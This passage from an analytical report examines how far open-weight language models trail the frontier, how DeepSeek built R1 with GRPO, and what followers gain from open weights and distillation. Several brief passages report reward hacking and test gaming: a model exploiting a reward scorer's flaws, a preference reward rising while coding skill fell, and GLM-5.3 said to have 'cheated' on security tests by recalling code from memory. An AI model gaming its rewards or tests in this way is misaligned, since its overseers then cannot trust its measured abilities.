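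The lag is longer when measured across more tests. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index built in the same general way as its main one. The Cyber ECI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

GLM-5.3 completed three of the security company Irregular's 13 long test scenarios at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and it followed a progression Irregular first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, about eight months earlier. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long tasks, but K3 had no verified solutions on Irregular's hardest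 set.

The lag in cyber security is probably about six months and shorter than it was in early 2025. In the 17-benchmark analysis, by contrast, the general gap has grown since January 2025. Both could be true if followers have recently put more work into cyber tasks. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains on cyber tasks to longer and more varied post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2.

### Why the estimates disagree

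The usual explanation is that followers train towards public tests, and some of this surely happens. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and reviewed runs in which GLM-5.3 had found them. In about 80% of those runs, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which can reveal the flaw. But Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Memorisation hides part of the gap only if it raises followers' scores more than leaders', which this test didn't measure.

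Whether a benchmark is public or private also doesn't fully explain CAISI's results. V4 Pro scored lowest on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public benchmark that DeepSeek had not included in its report. This suggests, as scaling01 suspected, that followers work hardest on the tests they expect buyers and journalists to look at, whether or not the followers have seen the questions.

Long tasks account for another part of the difference. The lag UK AISI measured rises from four months on short tasks to almost seven on the simulated networks. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete, found something similar in late 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 58 minutes, roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has only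 a few networks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the cyber skill for the next step or has lost track of the plan.

A follower can also lag in a skill because it has no data for it. CAISI found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but 40.0% on a cyber benchmark where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in cyber tasks is related to distillation, since Anthropic blocks advanced cyber requests and a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of such work. This would explain K3's scores, but the lack of examples can't be a lasting barrier if Z.ai made as much progress with GLM-5.3 through its own reinforcement learning as it says.

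Poor hosting could make open-weight models look worse than they are. People who run private tests avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers, so they often use a copy of the model hosted by another company, which may have faults that are hard to spot. This could inflate the lag on private tests in the 17-benchmark analysis. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' own scores.

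The way a tester prompts a model also affects its score. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and UK AISI says its own setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. Differences of that size could change an estimated lag by a month or two, but they are much too small to explain a score of 44% against 78% on PortBench.

### What "four months behind" means

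Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's estimate of eight describe nearly the same capability gap. Epoch AI's estimate corresponds to an average gap of eight ECI points, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5 in the month that GPT-5.5 came out, more than eight months after GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimate is only four months because it uses a generous rule for ties.

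"Four months behind" therefore means that the best open-weight model scores about the same, averaged over many tests, as a frontier model four months older. It doesn't mean that the open-weight model could replace the older one in every job. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short cyber tasks and had no measurable lag in competition mathematics, where most strong models now score close to 100%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6, which is four months older, scored 60%.

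For general capability in the first half of 2026, six to eight months is a better estimate of the gap than four. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which few developers are likely to have trained for. A project that needs a model for long, unsupervised work should plan for a gap of eight months or somewhat more, because followers do worst on the tests closest to such work.

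## What can a follower learn from published methods?

A developer that wants to stay six to eight months behind the frontier has to learn the leaders' methods within that time, and the easiest way is to read about them. Research papers and technical reports usually describe a model's architecture (how the parts of the network fit together and how large they are) and its training objective (the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower). Many also list hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before a run. All of this fits on a few pages, and a competent team can copy it directly.

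Reports usually leave out the data mixture, the reinforcement-learning environments (problems packaged with programs that check the answers), failed experiments, and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together. A follower has to work these out itself, buy them, or hire someone who knows them. Occasionally it has to start without any paper, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

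### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI disclosed very little about how o1-preview worked when it released the model in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before it answers. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* notes that OpenAI also disclosed that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems, so outsiders had to guess. *o1 a technical primer* explores four hypotheses about the method.

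Public research at the time offered several leads, including process reward models, which score each step of another model's reasoning, and Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had used to explore promising sequences of moves. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek tried both and dropped them. DeepSeek found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and harder to check, and that a model in training learns to exploit the scorer's flaws. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in a huge number of ways, and because DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search by judging unfinished answers.

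R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. It scored 79.8% on AIME, the school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1, and the two were about level on competitive programming. But it was behind on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.7%) and far behind on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1% against 47.0%). R1 had caught up mainly on problems whose answers a program can check, which its training rewarded it for solving. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily use the model from China.

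### How group-relative policy optimisation works

DeepSeek's method for training R1, which strengthens the attempts that score above their group's average, is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Write r_i for the reward that attempt i earns in a group of G attempts at the same question. In mathematics it is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a further reward for laying out the reasoning and answer in the required format. The attempt's advantage measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

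A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, then ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem strongly affects training. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

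Training changes the weights to raise this objective, averaged over attempts and questions:

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

Here ρ_i is the probability of the attempt under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Raising ρ_i for a good attempt, or lowering it for a bad one, increases the objective. The clip removes any benefit from moving ρ_i more than ε away from 1 in that direction, which stops one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for this.

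The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has the same clip but calculates the advantage using a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Predicting the reward is also very hard when a model reasons at length, because the model may later abandon what it wrote earlier. GRPO avoids the need for a value model by comparing finished attempts with each other.

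### The recipe, stage by stage

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek then built R1 in four further stages. The table shows the scores for each intermediate model from *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version in Nature. AlpacaEval gives models everyday requests and measures how often a language-model judge prefers the tested model's answers.

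| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1, with an extra reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuned the base model again, on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
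| R1 | Reinforcement learning on requests of all kinds | 79.8% | 87.6% |

DeepSeek built the data for the first fine-tuning from R1-Zero's solutions. It kept the correct and legible ones, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, and used V3 to rewrite more, which people then checked. Fine-tuning on this small set made the model more pleasant to use but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, and the next round of reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. To train Dev3, DeepSeek had Dev2 answer a large set of questions several times each and kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 in all. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.

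Only the last stage used reward models trained on preferences, which score how helpful and harmless an answer is. A model can learn to raise this score without getting any better, and DeepSeek saw the reward rise while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore limited this kind of training to a few hundred steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, adds that preference rewards are feasible only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid. The survey also describes the second fine-tuning as continuing from Dev2, whereas DeepSeek went back to the base model, so a team following the survey would not have reproduced DeepSeek's method.

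### What DeepSeek inferred, borrowed and invented

DeepSeek could infer from the o1 announcement that reinforcement learning on the chain of thought was worth a large effort, that longer reasoning was a good sign, and roughly what scores to aim for. The announcement did not make clear whether to reward steps or final answers, or whether to use search.

Much of the rest was public. OpenAI researchers had published PPO in 2017, and GRPO is a simplified version of it. Other groups had shown that models reason better when they write out their steps, and that a model can learn from its own correct solutions. DeepSeek used vLLM, an existing program for serving language models, to generate the model's attempts. It also got some help from OpenAI's models, because the web pages in V3's training data included many answers those models had written. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose.

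DeepSeek invented GRPO and published it early in 2024, months before o1. R1's new finding was that rewarding correct final answers, without any demonstrations, was enough to produce long, self-correcting reasoning in a large model. DeepSeek describes this as the first such result in open research. DeepSeek also devised the order of the later training stages.

To test whether the base model had absorbed the habit of reasoning from text by o1 or similar models, DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The method therefore works on a model that cannot have seen o1's output, although 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek doesn't make clear whether it also ran this experiment before o1 came out. If it did, it was already working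 towards a reasoning model.

### What the R1 papers left out

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper described the training stages, the rewards and the failed attempts in about twenty pages, but omitted the learning rates, the number of training questions and the cost. The Nature version followed in September with long appendices, which list 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 66,000 general requests. They also give nearly every setting for a trial run on a 32-billion-parameter model, including how often to replace the reference copy (every 400 steps). A follower that needed those numbers had to wait eight months for them, longer than DeepSeek had taken to match o1.

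DeepSeek released only samples of the data. It described V3's pre-training data as web pages and e-books but gave no breakdown that another laboratory could reproduce. The appendices outline the software that generates attempts, checks them, updates the weights and moves models on and off the chips between steps, but a follower still has to build and debug its own version.

The stated cost is also incomplete. Training R1-Zero and R1 and creating their fine-tuning data took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That excludes the pre-training of V3, and the cost table doesn't list the trial runs on smaller models that led DeepSeek to scale up the method.

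The recipe was also weakest on the work that now matters most commercially. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to check. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, only seven points above V3. A follower that copied the method exactly would still have had to build training environments for long tasks that use tools, where open-weight models trail furthest.

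Followers may be able to buy some of what the papers omit. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an anecdote that its author heard repeatedly in Beijing in early 2026. A leading laboratory pays a supplier about $10 million for an expert-labelled dataset, with one or two months of exclusivity. Once that period ends, Chinese laboratories buy part of the dataset for $1–2 million. The story is anonymous and unverified. If it is true, some of the lag comes from waiting for exclusivity to end, and better research would not shorten that wait.

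### Followers read each other

Once DeepSeek had published its method, others did not have to search for it themselves. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls R1 "quite influential" and suggests that it affected almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025. Others also adopted DeepSeek's architectures. One laboratory employee told AI Proem that months of in-house experiments could still produce worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

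Laboratories can learn from one another's published methods. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes how it generated many synthetic tool-use tasks and combined them with reinforcement learning. Z.ai's documentation for GLM-5 describes a system that speeds up reinforcement learning by letting its parts run without waiting for each other. DeepSeek's V4 report covers more efficient processing of long inputs. If each laboratory explores one problem and publishes what it finds, all of them can avoid repeating some of the approaches that failed for the others.

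Followers still have to train their own models. AI Proem's sources claimed that Kimi K2.5 was built on DeepSeek-V3, but AI Proem also cites an Nvidia model card, according to which Moonshot continued pre-training its own Kimi K2 base model on about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so whatever Moonshot borrowed, it then did about as much pre-training of its own, measured in tokens.

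Fully open projects such as Olmo 3 show the same limit more clearly, because their developers withhold nothing. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, helped by distillation. But Kimi K3 is almost ninety times as large, and Olmo's pre-training used about a hundredth of the compute of the largest runs of 2025. Openness has let a non-profit match much richer developers of small models, but it hasn't brought the non-profit near the frontier.

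The leaders can read all these reports too. Epoch AI notes that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature, and they can test a published idea on far more chips. When followers publish their methods, each can spend less to keep its position, but this probably does less to narrow the gap with the leaders, who get the followers' results for free and publish few of their own.

### Knowledge that travels with people

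Some of what a laboratory's engineers know never gets written down, such as how to tell from a graph that a training run is about to fail, or which published results won't hold up at a larger scale. Followers mostly get this tacit knowledge by talking to those engineers or hiring them.

Epoch AI counts gossip and job moves, such as those from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, among the main ways that methods leak out of leading laboratories. But people also move towards the leaders, who pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A follower in China may well lose more researchers than it gains.

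DeepSeek has also lost people. The Nature paper lists former staff at three Chinese universities, a high school and the trading firm Citadel Securities. AI Proem heard that rivals had poached some of DeepSeek's key researchers. Anyone who hired a member of the R1 team before September 2025 could have learned the missing settings months before they were published.

### The skills needed to use a paper

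In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the name "absorptive capacity" to a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm already knows, and that firms build it largely by doing their own research. Research therefore helps a firm use other people's discoveries as well as make its own.

The core members of DeepSeek's R1 team included Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO and wrote the first implementation, and the colleagues who had refined it. They also knew enough to persist when their first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. As those models' answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves. The method worked on larger models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. A team that could only afford the small models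 might have concluded that the method was useless.

A single setting can mislead a newcomer about a method. When DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse with one parameter at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but almost caught up with it at 1.0. Someone who had read the papers on PPO but never tuned it could easily have blamed the algorithm instead of the setting.

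MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can read everything their rivals publish. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that borrowed knowledge doesn't remove the need for experiments, and argues that copying therefore has limited value. These companies may also need the experiments to use borrowed knowledge at all. If so, a follower that cut experiments to save money would fall further behind.

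### Is it more useful to know that a method works, or how?

After one laboratory succeeds, others know that the goal is reachable and put more effort into it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. After OpenAI introduced o1, for example, Alibaba released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before DeepSeek had published its method. Similarly, a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months.

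The R1 case puts a rough ceiling on how much time published methods can save a follower. DeepSeek took 130 days to respond to o1-preview, so that is the most it could have saved if OpenAI had published everything on release day. In practice it would have saved less, because the two final reinforcement-learning runs needed almost 12 days and DeepSeek did not release V3, the model they started from, until December.

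The value of knowing that a method works is harder to measure, but it could be larger. By May 2024 DeepSeek had GRPO and its 230-billion-parameter V2, one of the models on which the method later succeeded, but it announced no reasoning model in the four months before o1. Perhaps it had no reason to risk a long and expensive training run until o1 appeared. Or it may already have been working toward a reasoning model, and o1 only sped up that work. The date of the Qwen2-Math experiment is unclear, so it doesn't rule this out.

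A laboratory as skilled as DeepSeek probably gained more from knowing that o1 existed than it would have from a paper about it. A leader can't easily hide that a capability is possible, since releasing a product reveals it. A weaker laboratory gains much less from that knowledge. It needs the recipe, the settings and the list of failures, which it gets when another follower decides to publish them. A new public or multinational project would start out as a weaker laboratory, so it would depend on laboratories like DeepSeek continuing to publish until it had built a research team that could work from less detail.

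## How far does a follower get by starting from open weights?

A follower that can't yet build a strong model from published papers can download one. With enough chips to run Kimi K3, it can match K3 without training anything. Improving on K3 takes more training, and the options differ in how much of the original work the follower can skip.

### What each option costs

Merging takes almost no compute because it involves no training. A developer averages the weights of several models that descend from the same base, such as one tuned for mathematics and one for code, and often gets one model with much of both skills. Merging mostly combines existing abilities, and simple averaging requires models with the same design.

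Fine-tuning on examples also takes little compute, since it skips pre-training and keeps most of the original post-training. In July 2026, for example, the American start-up Thinking Machines had its open-weight model Inkling fine-tune itself never to use the letter e, which took 96 training steps and about 27 minutes. But a short run like this changes a model's behaviour much more than its knowledge.

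To add knowledge, a follower can continue pre-training on new text, usually from one field. It can also run new reinforcement learning on the existing base. This still avoids repeating the original pre-training, but the follower needs its own problems, checkers and computers to run the model's attempts.

Of the ways to build on open weights, enlarging the model usually takes the most compute. The follower adds copies of some of the model's layers, then continues pre-training until the copies have learned different things. This keeps the benefit of the smaller model's training, but each further token takes as much compute as in any other model of the new size.

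Olmo 3's training run took 56 days and cost $2.75 million. To give a sense of the savings, the table applies the same daily rate to a follower who starts from Olmo's weights. The first two amounts of training in the table are only illustrations.

| Training the follower does | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the finished model for a day | 1 | $50,000 |
| Continues pre-training for a tenth of the original time | 4.7 | $230,000 |
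| Replaces all the post-training | 9 | $440,000 |
| Trains the whole model from scratch | 56 | $2,750,000 |

A follower that starts from open weights and replaces all the post-training spends 16% of the full training cost, not counting experiments and salaries. A follower that adds a lot of its own training saves a much smaller percentage.

### What Cursor added to Kimi

Cursor, an American code editor company, launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. It didn't mention that the model started from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in January, until users found out. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

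According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor also considered GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, but chose Kimi after testing the models' coding knowledge and their ability to keep track of a file through many edits. It then continued pre-training Kimi on a large dataset of mostly code, and ran reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions with the same tools as real sessions. The algorithm resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group is equally correct, that division turns trivial differences between them into large advantages.

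Cursor's Lee Robinson told critics that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, built from the same Kimi checkpoint, and The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* puts Cursor's own share of the compute at 85%. If both figures count compute the same way, Cursor used about three times as much compute as went into the base for Composer 2, and almost six times as much for Composer 2.5.

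The first ratio can be roughly converted into FLOP. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so Moonshot needed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to turn K2 into K2.5 by training it on 15 trillion tokens. Three times that is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly nine times the compute used for Olmo 3's pre-training, and counting K2's own pre-training would raise the figure further. Cursor avoided training a base model, but it still needed far more compute than most small laboratories have.

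The table compares Composer 2 with its base model and with GPT-5.4, all run in Cursor's software. Each model's developer published the figures in brackets.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% (73.0%) | 73.7% | 76.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% (50.8%) | 61.7% | 66.5% (75.1%) |

Cursor trained Composer 2 inside this software, but the other two models were not trained in it, which probably raises Composer's scores relative to theirs. Against Moonshot's own figures, the gain on SWE-bench Multilingual shrinks from almost nine points to less than one, while the gain on Terminal-Bench is still eleven points. The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' coding sessions. Those tasks are private, so other models are unlikely to have memorised them, but outsiders can't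 check the results.

The evidence is better for Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. It scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, well above the score Moonshot reported for the base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it also came third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Cursor started with a base model that was months behind the frontier in general capability and got close to the frontier in one commercially important field.

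### What Inkling took from Kimi

Inkling's connection with Kimi is much weaker. Thinking Machines trained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, without Kimi's weights. It used Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models to write examples for the first round of fine-tuning, which took a small fraction of the compute. This data served only to start post-training, although Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places it in the "final training phase". Most of the post-training compute went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. Thinking Machines also borrowed much of the design of Inkling's expert layers from DeepSeek-V3.

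Inkling came out almost six months after Kimi K2.5 and is about as capable on many tests. In Thinking Machines' comparison, Inkling scored 87.2% on GPQA Diamond to Kimi's 87.9%, and 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified to Kimi's 76.8%. It was clearly better on Terminal-Bench, with 63.8% to Kimi's 51.3%, but GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. A team that wanted only Kimi K2.5's general capability could have downloaded the model in January.

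Thinking Machines gained the ability to make its next base model. It improved its pre-training data and recipe for Inkling-Small, which matches or beats Inkling on many benchmarks with less than a third of the active parameters.

### Why the lags add up

Suppose a base model is b months behind the frontier when its weights come out, and a follower spends d months building on it. If the new training adds as much capability as the frontier gains in g months, the derivative comes out with a lag of

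b + d − g.

Kimi K2.5 came out 7.6 months after o3-pro, a frontier model it matched on the ECI. Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 followed Kimi K2.5 by almost two and almost four months. If Cursor's training had added nothing, they would have been about nine and eleven months behind the frontier. The frontier was rising by 14 ECI points a year, so Cursor's training had to add about two points for Composer 2 to keep the lag at 7.6 months, and about eleven for it to reach the frontier.

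The lag also keeps growing after release. Kimi K3 was about five and a half months behind the frontier by the planned release date of its weights. A derivative that took two months to build and added no capability would be about seven and a half months behind at its own release. If a new base model, just as far behind the frontier as K3 was, arrived every five months, the derivative's lag would grow to about twelve and a half months before its successor was ready. The follower's average lag would be about ten months.

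An extra two months of development time matters on long tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, the leading closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If development adds two months to the lag, the ratio rises to 2.24.

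### When post-training can beat the base

Cursor's results show that g can be larger than d in at least one field. This is easiest to achieve when a program can check the answers and the original developer did little training on the task. GLM-5.3's gains in cybersecurity are another example, if Z.ai is right that they came from post-training.

Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's successful attempts, so the model has to succeed occasionally. If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a correct one. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.16%, and the model will almost never learn from that problem. A stronger base model can therefore learn from problems that would waste compute if used to train a weaker one.

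Some researchers go further and argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at choosing solutions it could already find. Cursor tested this on Composer 2 by measuring how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. That rate rose during training along with the average score, so Composer 2 solved problems that its starting model would probably have missed even with several tries. This is evidence that the starting model doesn't set a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, but only for coding and a limited number of attempts.

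The results of post-training still depend on the quality of the base model. Cursor continued the pre-training of a smaller Qwen model for three different lengths of time, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. The exact relationship is uncertain because Cursor tested only three versions of one model, but the result suggests that post-training builds on a good base more than it makes up for a poor one.

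Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* has since announced that the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the compute, instead of starting from open weights. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* adds that Cursor intends the model to work beyond coding. Cursor seems to have reached the limit of Kimi K2.5, but the move could also reflect access to more chips, since Cursor had described itself as "bottlenecked by compute" before the partnership. Either way, Cursor didn't think post-training another open model was the best use of the new compute.

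### Will developers keep releasing weights?

In April 2026 the supply of open weights seemed to be shrinking. Meta, long the main American supplier, launched Muse Spark as a closed model. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba released three closed models within three days, including Qwen3.6-Plus. Alibaba had kept its most capable language models closed since Qwen3-Max in September 2025. Z.ai also announced a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo.

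Alibaba promised to keep releasing models in "developer-friendly sizes" while reserving the strongest for paying customers. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes such restrictions to Chinese laboratories' need for revenue. By its count, Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The laboratories did not give this explanation themselves, but it is plausible for companies that can't cover years of losses.

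The strongest Chinese models of the following months came out with open weights anyway. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, and Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6 in September. The commercial pressure remains, but several companies compete to supply open weights, so one company's decision to close its best model matters less than it did when Llama led.

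Meta returned in mid-October with Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks it above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Meta says it gave the open version extra safety training because people would run it without the company's other safeguards. A few days earlier, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) notes that Meta makes no money directly from either model, so its supply of open weights depends on the company continuing to see some other benefit.

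Mistral Large 4 is weaker counter-evidence because Mistral had announced the model by 17 October but had not released the weights a follower would need to build on it. Lambert also points out that without Muse Spark Open and Beam (the first model from the American start-up Reflection), more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. A follower that needs the strongest base therefore still depends on Chinese companies.

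### Licence limits

A downloadable model may come with conditions. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, calls Moonshot's modified version of the permissive MIT licence "not quite open source". Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open goes further, requiring products to display "Built with Muse", users to accept a list of permitted uses, and any company that earns more than $20 million a month to get a separate agreement to deploy the model. Cursor's reported revenue of $2 billion a year is about eight times that threshold.

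The terms also cover derivatives and the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a follower can safely use Muse Spark Open to write training data. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. A government-funded project can't count on lenient enforcement, although the licence does allow internal research and applications. The project could negotiate terms instead. Cursor, for example, used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under what Moonshot called an "authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

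If the releases stopped, followers could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but that base would fall another month behind the frontier every month. They would then have to pre-train a new one without the original developer's data recipe. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

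## How much does distillation contribute?

A follower can distil a model by training on its answers, even if the developer keeps the weights secret. Anthropic and some policy analysts in Washington credit distillation with much of the recent progress of Chinese laboratories. In experiments, it has greatly raised small models' scores for very little money, at least in mathematics. Its contribution at a laboratory that already builds strong models is much harder to measure.

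### Four ways to learn from a teacher

In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Write p_T(a) for the probability the teacher gives to token a as the next one, and p_S(a) for the student's. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ_a p_T(a) log p_S(a),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula, but sets p_T(a) to 1 for the token that actually came next and to 0 for all the others. Suppose a sentence reads "she stirred her tea with a spoon". Ordinary training treats "teaspoon" as just as wrong as "giraffe". A teacher might give "spoon" 80% and "teaspoon" 15%, so the student learns about both words from one sentence. Many versions also divide the models' raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities.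 A high temperature makes unlikely tokens count for more.

In practice this requires an open-weight teacher, since closed models' services rarely return the probabilities.

Training on the teacher's text requires only ordinary access to the teacher. The follower sends it questions and fine-tunes the student on the replies. The replies are more useful when they include the teacher's reasoning, which is why many American developers hide it.

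A student trained only on the teacher's text may not recover from its own mistakes. Once it makes an error that the teacher wouldn't make, it has to continue a text unlike anything in its training data. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an attempt and the teacher computes its own probabilities for every token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including at the points where the student went wrong. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, often gives only one reward for a whole attempt.

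Standard on-policy distillation needs the teacher's weights. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a black-box variant, and a follower can also ask a closed model to correct the student's attempts in writing. On-policy distillation is popular, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites many versions from 2026 alone.

The teacher can also act as a judge, grading the student's attempts at a task to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. This too requires only ordinary access. A program can check answers in school mathematics, but converting a large program to another language while keeping every feature requires a judge, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Followers can also have a strong model write new problems or remove errors from training data. Little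 of the teacher's wording then reaches the student, so outsiders would struggle to find traces of it in the finished model.

### Imitation in 2023

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models fell well short of ChatGPT on automatic tests. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before fine-tuning and 15% after, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

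The students mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained version 81% of the time. That version's answers were confident and well organised, so people without specialist knowledge easily missed the errors.

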